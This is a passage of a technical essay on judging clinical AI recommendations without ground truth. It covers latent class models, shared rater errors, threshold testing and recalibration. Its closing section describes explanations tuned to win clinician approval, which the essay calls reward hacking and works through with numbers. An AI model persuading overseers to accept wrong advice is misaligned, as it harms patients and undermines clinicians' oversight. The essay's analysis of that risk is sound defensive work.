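| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. The shares of the eight combinations must add up to 100%, so only seven can vary freely, which makes three raters just enough. An ordinary hospital log has only two raters, the AI and the treating clinician.

With two error rates per rater, there is no simple formula like the one above. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, use an iterative procedure they call "slow but sure". Software starts with a guess at each patient's true status and calculates every rater's error rates from these guesses. It then uses those rates to revise the probability that each patient has the condition, and repeats both calculations with the revised probabilities until the estimates barely change.

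Walter and Irwig apply the method to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently looked for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. At least two of them reported it in 76 men, so the starting guess is that only these 76 have it. On that guess, reader 1 missed 11 of the 76 (14.5%) and raised false alarms for 23 of the other 1,616 men (1.4%).

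The next step turns the guesses into probabilities. With the starting rates, a man whom only reader 1 marked as positive has about a 10% chance of having thickening. A man whom readers 1 and 2 marked, but reader 3 did not, has about a 90% chance. Counting the first man as a tenth of a case and the second as nine-tenths gives new error rates. The estimates settled after three rounds:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
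|---|---|---|---|
| Cases missed, by majority opinion | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Cases missed, by latent class model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| False alarms, by majority opinion | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| False alarms, by latent class model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

All three readers appeared better at finding cases when judged against the majority opinion than by the model's estimates, because the majority opinion counted a case as healthy if two of them missed it. But the model's estimates are imprecise. The standard error of reader 1's miss rate is 11.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 45%. Only about 90 of the 1,692 men had thickening by the model's estimate, and the miss rates depend on those men alone. In a hospital, a0 would be similarly hard to estimate precisely, because wrong recommendations are rare.

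Latent class models have an advantage over majority voting when raters are lenient. In the running table, clinicians accept 53.1% of wrong recommendations. If three such clinicians judged each recommendation independently, a majority would accept 55% of the wrong ones, and larger panels would do worse. A latent class model requires only that raters accept right answers more often than wrong ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small language model that meets this requirement, accepting 78.6% of wrong answers and 87.8% of right ones. However, the paper also finds that the size of the gap between these rates affects how well the truth can be recovered.

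### Two raters and two populations

A second group of patients can make up for a missing rater. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, apply two tests to everyone in two populations with different disease prevalence. Each population supplies three observable quantities, six in total. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the prevalence in each population.

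Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimate that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the tine 3.1%. Earlier researchers had given both tests to 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, and the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the tine 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, but the patients came from the same study that supplied the sanatorium data, and the comparison does not check the rate of false alarms. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less obviously reasonable for two skin tests, since a patient whose skin reacts weakly may test negative on both.

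A developer could treat two bands of explanation scores as the two populations and have the treating clinician and a second clinician judge each recommendation. But the method would then require a1 and a0 to be the same in both bands, and the developer needs to find out whether they are.

A second clinician who never sees the explanations can still help expose a problem. In the reversal described earlier, clinicians accepted 80.0% of recommendations in the lower band and 91.9% in the higher one, where accuracy was worse. Suppose the second clinician accepts 90% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones in both bands. That clinician's approval would fall from 76% to 69%. If both raters accepted right recommendations more often than wrong ones, and each rater's two acceptance rates were the same in both bands, their approval would have to rise or fall together. Movement in opposite directions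 proves that at least one of these assumptions is false, even if the developer doesn't know which recommendations were right. Movement in the same direction proves much less, because the treating clinicians' rates could still have changed.

### When raters share mistakes

In the first example, let the clinician now see the AI's answer before deciding. The clinician is still right in 80% of cases, but for partly different patients. Out of 1,000:

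| | Clinician decides alone | Clinician sees the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 770 |
| AI right, clinician wrong | 180 | 130 |
| AI wrong, clinician right | 80 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 70 |
| Agreement | 74% | 84% |

The AI's answer corrects 50 of the clinician's mistakes and causes 50 new ones. The outside doctor has seen nothing and agrees with each of the others as often as before. A developer who assumes independence would now calculate

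(0.68 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.907

for the AI, which corresponds to an accuracy of 98%. The estimate for the clinician rises to 86%, and the estimate for the outside doctor falls to 67%. None of the three true accuracies has changed. The only independent rater looks worse because the other two agree with each other more.

The error is larger for individual patients. In 280 of the 1,000 cases, the AI and the clinician agree and the outside doctor disagrees. If half the patients have the condition, the model estimates a 99% chance that the shared answer is right. The shared answer is right in 231 of those 280 cases, or 82.5%.

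Walter and Irwig warn that when some readers tend to make the same mistakes, another reader can look less accurate than they are. They acknowledge that this might explain why reader 2 had the highest estimated error rates in their X-ray results, since the same data would arise if readers 1 and 3 shared mistakes. The AI's answer can also influence clinicians' judgements, which a developer can avoid by using judgements logged before the clinicians saw it.

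Having raters work separately doesn't make their errors independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained 25 image classifiers on photographs of skin lesions and found that all of them misclassified the same images more often than chance would explain. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every classifier had got right. Their agreement with the recorded diagnosis (kappa) was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the difficult ones.

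Poor image quality explained part of this, and 18 of the 270 images were too blurred or otherwise poor for a confident diagnosis. Some recorded diagnoses may also have been wrong, which would make the classifiers and the dermatologists appear to fail together. In either case, a latent class model that assumed independence would give misleading estimates.

Suppose three raters are each right on 99% of easy cases and 61% of hard ones, and half the cases are easy and half are hard. Each rater's true accuracy is 80%. Any two of them agree in 75.2% of cases, and from this the formula for independent raters estimates each rater's accuracy at 85.5%, which is 5.5 percentage points too high.

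### Models that allow for dependence

Statisticians have extended latent class models to handle shared errors. *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes the two most common extensions. Fixed-effect models add terms for the extra agreement between particular raters. Latent trait models add a hidden quantity for each patient, such as disease severity, that affects several raters at once.

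The extra terms are extra unknowns. Allowing the AI and the clinician to share errors takes one term for patients who have the condition and another for those who don't, which makes nine unknowns for three raters and only seven observable quantities. The developer then needs a fourth rater or must supply the missing values by assumption. The example shows how much depends on them:

| Agreement between AI and clinician that the developer attributes to shared errors | AI | Clinician | Outside doctor |
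|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 85.7% | 66.8% |
| 4 points | 94.7% | 83.5% | 67.9% |
| 10 points (the true value) | 90.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| 16 points | 84.6% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

All four rows match the observed agreement rates exactly, so the data can't distinguish between them. A clinic that wanted at most 10% of recommendations to be wrong would accept the AI in the first three rows and reject it in the last.

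With four raters, the data provide six more observable quantities than the independence model has parameters, so a statistician can test whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig caution that the test may have little power to detect shared errors, and that a poor fit can have other causes. The developer must also decide which raters' errors to model as dependent. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding this in advance from knowledge of how the tests work. Dependence is obvious between an AI and a clinician who has read its output, but less obvious between two doctors who trained at the same hospital. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, note that researchers often can't tell whether errors are dependent, or whether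 the dependence affects every patient, only those with the disease, or only those without it.

### Borrowing calibration from another model

A different approach replaces the panel of raters with one trusted source of probabilities. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with an accurate but overconfident model, the *primary*, and a weaker model, the *reference*. They assume that the reference is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. Without using outcomes, they adjust the primary until its probabilities no longer contradict those of the reference.

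In their example, both models predict whether an investment will double in value. The primary model gives a probability of 10% for half the cases (group A) and 70% for the other half (group B). The reference model gives 50% for all of them. Kong and colleagues call two models *mutually calibrated* if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. These two aren't, because the primary's forecasts average 40% and the reference's average 50%. A bettor who took suitable bets with both models would make money on average, whatever the outcomes.

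We assume the reference is calibrated, so the primary must be wrong. The correction is a *projection*, which moves the primary's forecasts as little as possible to remove the contradiction. If squared error measures the distance, 10% becomes 20% and 70% becomes 80%, which brings the average to 50%. The primary's average squared error then falls by 0.01, however the positive cases divide between the two groups. Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement of this kind exists exactly when the models are not mutually calibrated. If the primary's forecasts had been 30% and 70%, the reference would have given no reason to change them.

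They tested the method on three families of language models with about eight billion parameters each. The primary was the version trained to follow instructions, which is usually more accurate but overconfident, and the reference was the version from before that training. The expected calibration error fell by more than 40% in every case:

| Model | MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) |
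|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.127 to 0.035 | 0.136 to 0.064 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.253 to 0.134 | 0.210 to 0.105 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.166 to 0.022 | 0.169 to 0.057 |

Accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling, a standard method that requires labelled answers, had a lower calibration error in three of the six comparisons and a higher one in the other three. The improvement was much smaller when the researchers substituted a reference that gave every option the same probability.

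Whether the correction helps depends entirely on the assumption about the reference. In the investment example, if 40% of the investments really double, the primary was right on average and the correction increases the squared error by 0.01. The correction helps only if the true figure is above 45%, and so closer to the reference than to the primary. Kong and colleagues derive a general version of this condition and recommend the method only where prior knowledge or a small labelled sample supports the choice of reference.

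A clinic would need the same kind of evidence before using clinicians' approval as the reference, because approval can be higher where accuracy is lower, as in the reversal. A risk calculator that is well calibrated at one hospital may not be at another with sicker patients, and finding out requires outcomes or independently reviewed cases. The method could reduce the number of reviews a developer needs, but not eliminate them.

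Better probabilities also don't guarantee a better gate. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B had turned out positive, the reference would still be calibrated and the correction would still reduce the squared error by 0.01. But the corrected forecasts would rank the groups in the wrong order, and a 50% threshold would pass the worse one. Kong and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions, where each model spreads its probability over a few options. They did not test explanation scores, and they warn that the calculation may become infeasible for open-ended answers, which include most written diagnoses.

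### Stability as a signal

Software can run a model repeatedly on the same case, or on slightly altered copies, and record how often the answer or the explanation changes. This requires no outcomes or clinicians. A model that gives three different diagnoses in ten runs is wrong in at least some of them, so instability is a good reason to suspect errors.

Stability is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The pneumonia model described earlier would have assigned patients with asthma a low risk on every run. Agreement among models has the same weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that vote entropy, a measure of disagreement among AI judges, is zero both when all the judges are right and when all of them are wrong.

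Adejumobi and Adeniya (2026), in *Decision-Calibrated Explainable AI for Reliability-Aware Clinical Predictions*, built a gate that accepts a prediction, accepts it with caution or defers it, depending on how stable the prediction and its explanation are. To measure stability, they made small random changes to patients' data and checked whether the prediction stayed the same and whether the same features still drove it. They tried the gate with three types of model that predict death in hospital, using data from 1,000 intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-IV database.

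How well stability indicated correctness depended on the model. For logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, more stable predictions were more often correct. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave stable predictions even when they were wrong. For a small neural network, changes in the explanation did not consistently accompany errors. Adejumobi and Adeniya conclude that stability is not a universal proxy for reliability. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed and covers one prediction task, but one clear exception is enough to refute a universal rule. They could find the exception only because the database records who died. A developer without outcomes would not know whether a model behaved like the logistic regression or like XGBoost.

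Treating repeated runs as independent raters in a latent class model would make the estimates of correctness worse. Ten runs of one model share the same training and systematic errors, so they agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* addresses this with a model for correlated repeated judgements.

### Keeping the experts' disagreement

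The methods so far assume that each case has one true answer and that only the raters are uncertain about it, but sometimes the available evidence doesn't settle the diagnosis. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Annotation uncertainty* comes from unreliable labelling, and more or better-trained experts can reduce it. *Inherent uncertainty* remains because a photograph or a short note contains too little information.

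One study examined a system that chooses among 419 skin conditions. Six dermatologists each looked at the photographs of a case and listed the conditions they considered possible, in order of likelihood. The usual practice is to combine the lists into one label and grade the AI against it. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), which introduced the data, reports that the combined labels from two panels of three dermatologists had the same leading diagnosis in 71% of cases, while two individual dermatologists chose the same one in 58%.

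A single label can conceal disagreement between dermatologists. For one image, some dermatologists ranked haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, first, and others ranked melanoma first. The standard method gives a first choice a weight of 1, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3. If tied conditions share a rank, haemangioma receives 30% of the total weight and melanoma 29%. The method then treats haemangioma as the true diagnosis, so an AI can score full marks without mentioning melanoma.

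Stutz and colleagues instead keep a distribution over the possible diagnoses. They use a statistical model to generate many sets of probabilities compatible with the six lists, and count how often the AI's three suggestions include the leading diagnosis. For this image, an AI that listed both haemangioma and melanoma included the leading diagnosis in every set. An AI that left out melanoma included it in 70% of the sets under one statistical model and 52% under another.

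At least a quarter of cases had substantial uncertainty about the leading diagnosis. Measured accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable sets, and grading against single labels usually overstated accuracy. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases could still belong to more than one group. A developer comparing two score bands could therefore see a difference of a few points that came only from how the experts' opinions were combined, and mistake it for a difference in accuracy.

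For a threshold, this means that correctness, Y, can take a value between 0 and 1 when a case is disputed. A recommendation supported by two-thirds of the plausible diagnoses would count as 0.67 rather than 0 or 1. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) also calibrates an AI's confidence against the spread of expert labels. For skin lesions, however, it used nine simulated dermatologists per image because no suitable public data existed. Their disagreement depended only on the diagnosis, so a blurred photograph produced no more disagreement than a clear one of the same condition.

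The spread of expert opinion also doesn't give the probability of disease. If 29% of the weight falls on melanoma, it doesn't follow that 29% of such patients have it. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) notes that adding experts leads to the true probabilities only if the experts' answers follow those probabilities to begin with. Stutz and colleagues also assume that the dermatologists err independently. They have no data to determine how far to trust the dermatologists, so they treat that trust as a setting and report results over a range of values.

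Even a perfect rater scores badly when the labels are close to arbitrary. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an expert and someone labelling at random may perform alike when the reference answers are uncertain enough. Low measured accuracy in a score band with many ambiguous cases may therefore be due more to the cases than to the AI.

### Bounds without assumptions

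Without any assumptions, such as independent errors or a calibrated reference, agreement places no limit on the AI's accuracy. Whatever the level of agreement, the AI's answer could match the true diagnosis in every case or in none. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) reaches a similar position for panels of language models. Because the models share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods, the paper drops the assumption of independent errors, which leaves a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

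If the AI and the clinician give different yes-or-no answers in 16% of cases, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 16%. The agreement rate alone can't show how many of those errors each one made.

The range narrows considerably if an earlier audit established that the clinician is right in 80% of cases. The AI and the clinician disagree in 16% of cases, so their error rates can differ by at most 16 percentage points. Since the clinician's error rate is 20%, the AI's is between 4% and 36%, which means the AI is right in 64% to 96% of cases. This holds even if the clinician has copied the AI's answers. The range includes the true figure in the example, 90%, but is too wide for a clinic to determine whether the AI meets a 10% error target. Knowing that the outside doctor is right in 70% of cases doesn't narrow it further.

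A developer may instead set limits on the acceptance rates. Suppose a1 lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and a0 between 0.30 and 0.60, and both can vary with the explanation score. A band with 80% agreement then has an accuracy between 57% and 91%, and a band with 85% agreement has one between 71% and 100%. The ranges overlap, so accuracy could be lower in the band with more agreement. The limits also need support. In the reversal, they would put the higher band's accuracy at 91% or more, but the true figure was 70% because clinicians there accepted more of the wrong recommendations than the limits allow.

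## Choosing the threshold and keeping it valid in use

To choose a threshold from reviewed cases, a developer needs a rule that allows for chance. If 100 reviewed cases score above 0.7 and eight are wrong, the observed error rate is within a 10% limit, but the true rate may not be. The rule also has to account for how many thresholds the developer tried, because trying several makes it more likely that one will meet the limit by chance.

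### Testing thresholds from strictest to laxest

One such rule comes from research on language models as judges. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had models pick the better of two texts and accepted a pick only if the model's confidence passed a threshold. They chose the threshold by *fixed-sequence testing*, a method from clinical trials. For a gate on explanation scores, the steps are:

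1. Choose a tolerated error rate, such as 10%, and a confidence level, such as 90%.
2. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to laxest before looking at the reviews.
3. At the strictest threshold, count the reviewed cases that score at or above it and the errors among them. Then compute the exact upper confidence bound, which is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still turn up at least 10% of the time.
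4. If the bound is within the tolerated rate, move on to the next threshold. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

Suppose reviewers judge 400 recommendations, drawn at random from a system with the accuracies in the first section's table of score bands:

| Threshold | Reviewed cases at or above it | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
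| 0.9 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% | Pass |
| 0.8 | 120 | 6 | 5.0% | 8.6% | Pass |
| 0.7 | 180 | 13 | 7.2% | 10.4% | Fail, so stop |
| 0.6 | 240 | 24 | 10.0% | | Not tested |

The developer would use a threshold of 0.8. Had the developer known which recommendations were correct, a threshold of 0.6 would have met the same 10% target and let through twice as many recommendations. The threshold is higher because there were only 400 reviews, and a larger sample might have allowed 0.7.

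Testing the thresholds in order guards against accepting one that passes by luck. The procedure can end on a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test. The chance of this is at most 10%, however many thresholds came before it. A developer who tried 20 thresholds in any order and kept the best would need a stricter test for each one, usually by dividing the 10% by 20 (the Bonferroni correction).

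The smallest useful sample is one without errors. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in 22 cases would be 0.9²², or 9.8%, so 22 clean cases support a rate below 10% with 90% confidence. For a rate below 5%, the developer needs 45, because 0.95⁴⁵ is 9.9%. Each error raises the requirement:

| Errors found | Cases needed for a limit of 10% | Cases needed for a limit of 5% |
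|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 45 |
| 1 | 38 | 77 |
| 2 | 52 | 105 |

With the Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds, the 22 would become 51.

These counts include only cases above the threshold, so if a gate passes 60% of recommendations, reviewers need to check about 37 random cases to get 22 that count. The counts are also minimums, and a good system will often fail the test with so few cases. A gate with a true error rate of 5% has only a 32% chance of producing 22 cases in a row without an error. If only ten reviewed cases reach the strictest threshold, the upper bound on the error rate there is 20.6% even with no errors, and testing stops at that first threshold. The list should therefore start at a threshold that enough cases can pass.

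Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,000 random splits of a set of pairs of summaries, using 500 cases for calibration in each split and a target of 90% agreement with people. The procedure met the target in 90.8% of splits while judging 55.7% of the pairs. When they instead chose the loosest threshold with observed disagreement below 10%, GPT-4 met the target in only 47.5% of splits. GPT-4 and the other judges in the study are now several generations old, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the model.

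### The guarantee follows the label

Step 3 requires a definition of error. Jung and colleagues counted any disagreement with the majority of human annotators as an error, so their guarantee concerns agreement with that majority. Majority opinion is about as close to the truth as anyone can get when the question is which of two summaries is better, but a diagnosis can be wrong even if everyone accepts it.

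A hospital that runs the test on its log of approvals gets a guarantee only about approvals. In the reversal described earlier, clinicians overrode 81 of 1,000 recommendations in the higher score band and 200 of 1,000 in the lower one. The upper bound on the higher band's override rate is 9.3%, so that band passes a 10% limit. Adding the lower band raises the override rate to 14%, so the test stops. The procedure has worked as designed, but the gate now shows only the higher band, which is the less accurate one. Using a log ten times as long would make the developer more confident in the same choice.

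Running the test on a reviewed sample gives a guarantee about agreement with the reviewers. This is much closer to what the clinic wants, though it doesn't protect against mistakes the reviewers share. The test is also safe when the score is bad. If high scores go with wrong answers, as in the faithfulness test by Bolla and colleagues, errors are common at the strictest threshold, so the first test fails and the gate shows nothing.

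Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, show the same limit in clinical software. They used 2,500 decisions and 11 models to certify when a compressed model could replace the full version in accepting or rejecting findings from patient records. Their guarantee covers agreement with the full model, and they note that it does not correct the full model's errors.

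An overall guarantee can also hide high disagreement in a subgroup. With a 5% limit, the compressed models' disagreement was at most 3.9% on new cases, but it reached 17.4% among the findings that one model rejected. Lazem and Teahan then set separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections. Three models had to send every rejection to the full version, two of them because they had made too few rejections to certify. A clinic that wants a guarantee for each specialty or type of advice will face the same shortage, since every group needs its own 22 or 45 clean cases.

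Random mistakes in the labels mostly make the system less useful. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers mislabel a random 10% of cases, 14% will look wrong, and the test will produce a stricter threshold than necessary. *IntroConformal* (2026) flipped up to 15% of the labels for a model that describes images, and abstention rose from 25% to 77% while the error rate stayed below its limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), 10% random flips left a system answering only 8.5% of questions, again without exceeding the limit.

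Automation bias causes systematic errors in clinicians' labels. In the higher band of the reversal, most of the clinicians' mistakes were acceptances, which made the band look safer than it was. *IntroConformal* acknowledges that systematic bias of this kind could make the threshold too permissive. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of a similar risk in adjusting stated probabilities, because recalibrating them towards annotators' agreement can make them less accurate as estimates of the truth.

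### Successors from 2026

Jung and colleagues (2024) assumed that disagreement falls as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this often fails. With newer judges and a target of 85% agreement, Jung and colleagues' method met the target in about 90% of runs on two datasets, but in only 73.6% and 46.9% on two others. Jin, Tao and colleagues trained a small network to produce confidence scores whose order better matched agreement. This raised the two lower figures to 79.2% and 51.6%, still well below 90%.

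A badly ordered score shouldn't be enough to break the guarantee. The argument about the first unacceptable threshold holds whatever the order of the risks, so poor ordering should only make the test stop early and withhold more. Jin and colleagues chained three judges, each with its own threshold, and checked agreement on finite test sets, either of which could have contributed to the shortfall. In any case, a developer should check the chosen threshold on reviewed cases that weren't used to choose it.

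Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use the same exact bound but calibrate it on whether a judge's verdict is factually correct. Their system has two thresholds. If the judge is unsure, the system searches the web and tries again, and it abstains only if the judge is still unsure. The basic guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Because the system instead compares many pairs and picks the one that accepts the most cases, they also report a conservative version with the Bonferroni correction. They tested trivia and other general questions with known answers, which a ward doesn't have, but a clinical gate could similarly fetch a missing laboratory result before escalating.

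*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the human-agreement guarantee from two candidates to several. The method has two stages whose guarantees multiply, so 95% at each stage gives about 90% overall. Choosing among several diagnoses is the same kind of problem for an AI, but the guarantee still covers only agreement with humans.

### Putting a cost on each mistake

The test takes the tolerated error rate as given. One way to choose it is to compare the harm from the gate's two possible mistakes, showing a wrong recommendation and needlessly escalating a right one. Suppose showing a wrong recommendation is five times as harmful as escalating a right one. If a recommendation has probability p of being right, showing it has an expected harm of 5 × (1 − p) and escalating it has an expected harm of p. The two are equal at p = 5/6, so the gate should show a score band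 if more than 83.3% of its recommendations are right.

In the first section's table, the bands from 0.6 upwards meet this condition. Of the thresholds 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, 0.6 also has the lowest weighted error total. At 0.6, the system shows 60 wrong recommendations and withholds 240 right ones, for a total of 5 × 60 + 240 = 540. The total is 570 at 0.8 and 700 at 0.4.

Other cost ratios move the threshold. The last column uses agreement in place of accuracy, with the constant acceptance rates of the running table:

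| Cost of showing a wrong one, relative to escalating a right one | Show a band if accuracy exceeds | Best threshold | Threshold if agreement stands in for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.4 | Show everything |
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.8 | Show nothing |

Agreement varies much less between bands than accuracy does. A gate based on agreement therefore switches from showing everything to showing nothing over a range of costs where the right threshold moves in steps. A developer would have to convert agreement into accuracy before setting the threshold.

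This calculation leaves out the downsides of withholding a wrong recommendation. A specialist has to look at every escalated case, and escalation may itself do harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians without any model. If escalation has these downsides, the best threshold is lower. To choose it, a clinic needs accuracy figures and also needs to know how well its clinicians do on the cases the gate sends back to them.

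### A threshold from physicians' own answers

Exam boards often set a pass mark from the performance of a reference group. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. Physicians at leading hospitals wrote answers to 285 randomly chosen cases, and a separate group of physicians scored them. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so the researchers set the threshold at 10. An AI answer that scores below 10 earns no credit, and one that scores above 10 earns more credit the higher it scores.

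The physicians wrote their own answers instead of reacting to an AI's, so an AI's rationale could not sway them, as it could if the threshold were set from their approvals. But the method measures what physicians usually write down, which may be a short, correct answer that doesn't mention most of the criteria. The median score was 9, so at least half of the physicians' own answers fell below the threshold.

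The threshold also depends on choices that have little to do with safety. Residents made up 80 of the 135 physicians who wrote or scored answers, and a more senior group might have produced a different average. The benchmark excludes cases on which three AI models together met more than half of the criteria, so the physicians may have faced harder cases than usual. Physicians scored the answers that set the threshold, while a stricter AI grader scores most of the models, so the two sets of scores aren't quite comparable. All criteria count equally, although missing a dangerous drug interaction matters more than missing a point of communication.

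Zheng and colleagues say that 10 is not a universal safety threshold or a rule for deploying a system. To use it in a gate, a developer would have to review answers on both sides of it and count the wrong ones. The fixed-sequence test does this, and it could start from any other number equally well.

### A protocol for calibration before release

ClinGuard, the system for supervising AI agents that coordinate care, comes with a detailed calibration procedure. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a threshold on the confidence of software that extracts clinical facts from text, such as whether a patient is unstable:

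1. The system runs silently with a conservative threshold of 0.9. It records every decision and carries out none.
2. The team collects a few hundred cases for each care pathway and hospital unit. The researchers call this a working minimum and not a validated sample size.
3. Clinicians who did not design the pathway review a sample with extra cases near the threshold. Where they disagree, the team keeps the disagreement as a sign that the rule is underspecified.
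4. The pathway's owner chooses a threshold, weighing unnecessary alerts against missed problems, and records the reasons.
5. After a further review, the system goes live in a mode in which a person approves every action.
6. A new model, pathway or set of policies invalidates the calibration, and the team starts again.

Extra reviews near the threshold help a team decide whether to move it slightly, but they provide little information about wrong recommendations with very high scores, the kind a persuasive rationale would produce. The exact bound also requires a random sample, so the team can't simply count the errors in a sample enriched with cases near the threshold. It would have to weight the cases, as described earlier, or draw a separate random sample for the test.

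A developer who adapts the ceiling on overrides described earlier may need to reverse the response to a high override rate. ClinGuard treats a high rate as alert fatigue and loosens the threshold. In a gate that shows recommendations, clinicians override the recommendations themselves, so a high rate is a reason to consider tightening the threshold.

The compression study by Lazem and Teahan supports the sixth step. They compared two ways of storing the same models at four bits per weight. The share of decisions they could certify ranged from 0% to 94% across models with one method, and from 82% to 100% with the other. A vendor might not tell a hospital about such a change. The MIMIC-III thresholds also carried over poorly to other models.

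Frequent recalibration increases the risk of accepting a threshold that is too loose. Suppose a team tests a looser threshold every month on fresh cases, and the threshold's true error rate is exactly at the limit. Each test has up to a 10% chance of passing it by luck, so the chance of at least one false pass over a year is as high as 72%. Dividing the 10% among the 12 planned tests keeps the yearly chance to at most 10%, but the smallest error-free sample that can pass a 10% error limit rises from 22 cases to 46.

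The evidence for ClinGuard so far comes from bench tests. Wu and colleagues inserted faults such as a made-up policy number or a missing document into 1,500 proposed actions, and the system caught 91.1% of those based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of those based on hospital records. They had derived the types of fault from the system's own rules, so these figures don't show how it would handle unanticipated errors. In the load test, the system approved none of the 674 proposals, partly because required documents were missing from the data, so the path to approval remains untested. The protocol is sensible but has no clinical results yet. The team plans a randomised trial at Duke Health that would start each unit in silent mode.

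### Withheld recommendations leave no overrides

If a threshold is too low, the log will contain some evidence of it, because clinicians will override at least a few of the extra errors. The log will contain no evidence that a threshold is too high, because nobody sees the recommendations that are withheld. If the clinic in the first section's table raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, the error rate among the recommendations shown would fall from 10% to 5%, and overrides would probably fall too, but the number of right recommendations withheld would rise from 240 to 495 per 1,000.

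The threshold can then drift in one direction, becoming stricter. A team that adjusts it using the log can find reasons to tighten it in clinicians' responses to low-scoring recommendations. Once the gate withholds those recommendations, no new responses arrive that could justify loosening it. Singh and colleagues report that the suppression bias described earlier made recommendations gradually disappear from their own deployment. A clinician who learns to carry out a recommendation after it has disappeared has no chance to accept it.

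The remedy is to review a random sample of withheld recommendations at regular intervals. The gate at 0.6 withholds 400 of every 1,000 recommendations. If reviewers judged 50 of those 400 and found 30 right, the 95% interval for the share that are right would run from about 46% to 74%, or 186 to 294 of the 400. That is precise enough to show that the gate withholds many right recommendations, but not to choose a new threshold. To choose one, the team would review more cases from the band just below the current threshold and run the fixed-sequence test again.

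The clinic could also show clinicians a small random sample of the withheld recommendations. This would provide override data below the threshold, but it would expose patients to advice that the clinic has reason to distrust, and the responses would still show only whether clinicians agreed. Independent review avoids both problems and takes only the reviewers' time.

### Explanations tuned for approval

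A developer can raise clinicians' approval without improving any recommendations. Choosing between prompt versions by acceptance rate favours the rationales clinicians accept most, as does training that rewards approval. Some of the gain may come from clearer reasons for correct advice, but the experiment with medical students in Wuhan suggests that acceptance of wrong advice may rise more. Wu and colleagues describe the general pattern as reward hacking, in which a system optimised for a measurable proxy learns to score well on it without doing the intended task.

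Suppose new rationales raise the acceptance rates in the running table from 0.897 to 0.93 for right recommendations and from 0.531 to 0.80 for wrong ones. Overrides fall from 15% to 8.7%, which satisfies a 10% limit. But 12.8% of recommendations are still wrong, and clinicians now accept 102 wrong ones per 1,000 recommendations instead of 68.

Explanation scores can also rise if the grader rewards the qualities that persuade clinicians. Suppose the rewriting adds 0.2 to every score. With a threshold of 0.6, recommendations that used to score between 0.4 and 0.6 now pass. The gate used to show 600 of every 1,000 recommendations, and 10% of those were wrong. It now shows 800, and 15% are wrong, although the threshold and the recommendations haven't changed. A change in how the system writes its rationales should therefore prompt recalibration, just as a new model does.

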